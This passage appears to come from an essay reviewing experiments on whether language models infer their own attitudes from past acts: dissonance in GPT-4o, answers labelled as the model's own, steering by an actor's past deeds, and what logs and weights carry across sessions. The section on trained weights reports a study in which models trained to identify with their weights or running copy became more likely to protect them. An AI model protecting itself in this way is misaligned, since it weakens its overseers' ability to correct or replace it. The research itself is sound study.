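In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. People who write an essay against their own view often move toward the view they defended, especially if they believe they chose to write it. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 50 essays supporting Vladimir Putin, 50 opposing him and 50 on an unrelated topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin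 from its broad knowledge. The ratings after favorable and unfavorable essays differed by about two standard deviations.

In half of the 900 trials in a second study, the model was told that it could choose freely which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful. In the other half, it was ordered to write a particular essay. The gap between the two kinds of essay was 2.3 standard deviations with the choice and 1.8 without it. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the effect of choice.

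Most of GPT-4o's shift seems not to have come from drawing conclusions about its own attitudes. If it had, GPT-4o should have drawn weaker conclusions from essays it had to write, just as the smoker learned nothing about his willpower when others made him persevere. But about three-quarters of the gap appeared even without a choice, whereas people who have no choice usually change their attitudes little.

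Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study and varied who supplied the essay. The ratings shifted toward the essay's view even when the user had written the essay, which shows that an essay in the context is enough to move them. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choosing and obeying, so their results do not explain the extra shift that came with choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and offered new data against the criticism.

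A stricter test would vary both whether the model is told it has a choice and who wrote the essay. If the words "freely choose" strengthened the effect just as much for an essay by another writer, the model would not be drawing a conclusion about itself.

An essay contains arguments and a tone, which can influence a later answer whoever wrote it. Other experiments avoid this problem by showing the model only a bare answer and changing the label. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and had them answer on a seven-point scale. They then planted an answer that the model had not favored and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. This is how often three older models came to prefer the planted answer to their original one:

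| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Further tests showed that most of the label's effect came from the word "your". The effect was much smaller in the five newer models, where the gap between the model's own answer and another AI's was at most 27 percentage points, and only 5 points for GPT-5.4.

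*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a similar result. Models tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. Models then changed their minds in 33% of cases when they could see the answer and 31% when they couldn't.

These experiments show that models can treat an answer differently if it is supposedly their own, but not that the models infer anything about their dispositions. Speakers in the dialogues a language model learns from usually stand by what they have said, so a model that predicts dialogue well will tend to repeat an answer labeled as its own. In Wang and Koch's experiment, the model had never given the planted answer, so there was no past act to learn from.

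An inference about character should also carry over to a different kind of decision. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, tested this by asking models to act as a person such as Alex, who must decide how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Before deciding, the model read about something good, bad or neutral that Alex had done on an unrelated occasion. How good or bad this earlier conduct was systematically affected the models' choices.

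La Cava and Tagarelli also compared the models' internal activity after good and neutral histories and found a consistent difference. Adding this difference to the activity after a neutral history shifted the choice one way, and subtracting it shifted the choice the other way. The effect was stronger than that of the written histories. The models therefore seem to represent something about the actor's past conduct that goes beyond particular words. But the actor is Alex, so the models may represent his conduct without representing it as their own, much as a reader forms a view of a character in a novel.

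A record of past acts does not always lead to self-perception. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people whose actions a language model generates from their memories and current observations. Some of these actors follow Bem's theory, using an explicit procedure to infer their attitudes from what they have done. A minimal actor without this procedure showed no change of attitude in any of the experiments.

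The effect of a stated self-description also varies between models. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tested this by showing models the beliefs they had expressed earlier and then observing their behavior in a simulation of trust. The rank correlation between beliefs and behavior rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma 2 27B.

None of these experiments involves self-signaling, since the model never chose an earlier answer for its effect on a later one. The researchers also did not vary whether the model could recall why it had given an answer, the condition on which Bénabou and Tirole's theory depends.

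### What notes and logs leave out

A language model that starts a conversation with no record of earlier ones is forgetful in the formal sense. But as La Cava and Tagarelli note, models that act for users increasingly have records of earlier actions in their context, from the conversation history or a memory. Such records can help a program as the coin in his pocket helped the driver. How much they help depends on what they cover. An assistant whose notes concern a single user can't learn from them what other copies are doing for other users.

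A log of a conversation records what the model wrote but not how likely it was to write something else. In Wang and Koch's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its preferred answer to a dilemma with an average probability of 98%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its own with a probability of about 69%. In both cases, a log would show only a single number on the scale. Similarly, a log of the smoker's behavior would record that he abstained but not how strong his craving was.

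The analogy is weaker if the log is complete. A developer who has kept the same model and the full text can run the model on that text again and recalculate the probabilities, whereas the smoker can't bring back Saturday's craving to measure it. A session that receives only a short summary, such as "asked before deleting files", is closer to the smoker's position. The summary records the act but not the circumstances, so the session can't tell whether the assistant asked out of caution or because it was told to.

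### Whether trained weights are a shared memory

Someone might object that copies of a language model don't really forget one another, because they all have the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to any text. Whatever training has put into the weights is available in every conversation.

Training can give a model beliefs about itself that affect its choices. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained versions of five models to identify with different things, such as their weights, the single running copy or a goal. The training texts described what the model was but contained no preferences, intentions or actions. The models still became more likely to protect whatever they had learned to identify with. Of 75 comparisons, 72 went in the expected direction, and the models did not become more resistant to change in general.

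According to *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), a model trained to react in a certain way can also acquire the beliefs that would explain the reaction. This resembles self-perception, except that the researchers chose the reactions and the training changed the model itself.

The objection is right that copies share a great deal, including their dispositions and perhaps some knowledge of those dispositions. But the weights are the same in every conversation, so a copy can't learn from them which conversation it is in or what has happened in the others. The driver likewise remembers his plan perfectly at both exits but can't use it to tell them apart.

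A model's weights can carry information from one episode to another only if a developer trains the model further on records of the first. Until then, a copy running in the afternoon can't draw on what another copy did that morning. Training on the morning's record would also change the dispositions that the record was evidence about, so it is more like habit in Becker and Murphy's theory than like self-signaling.
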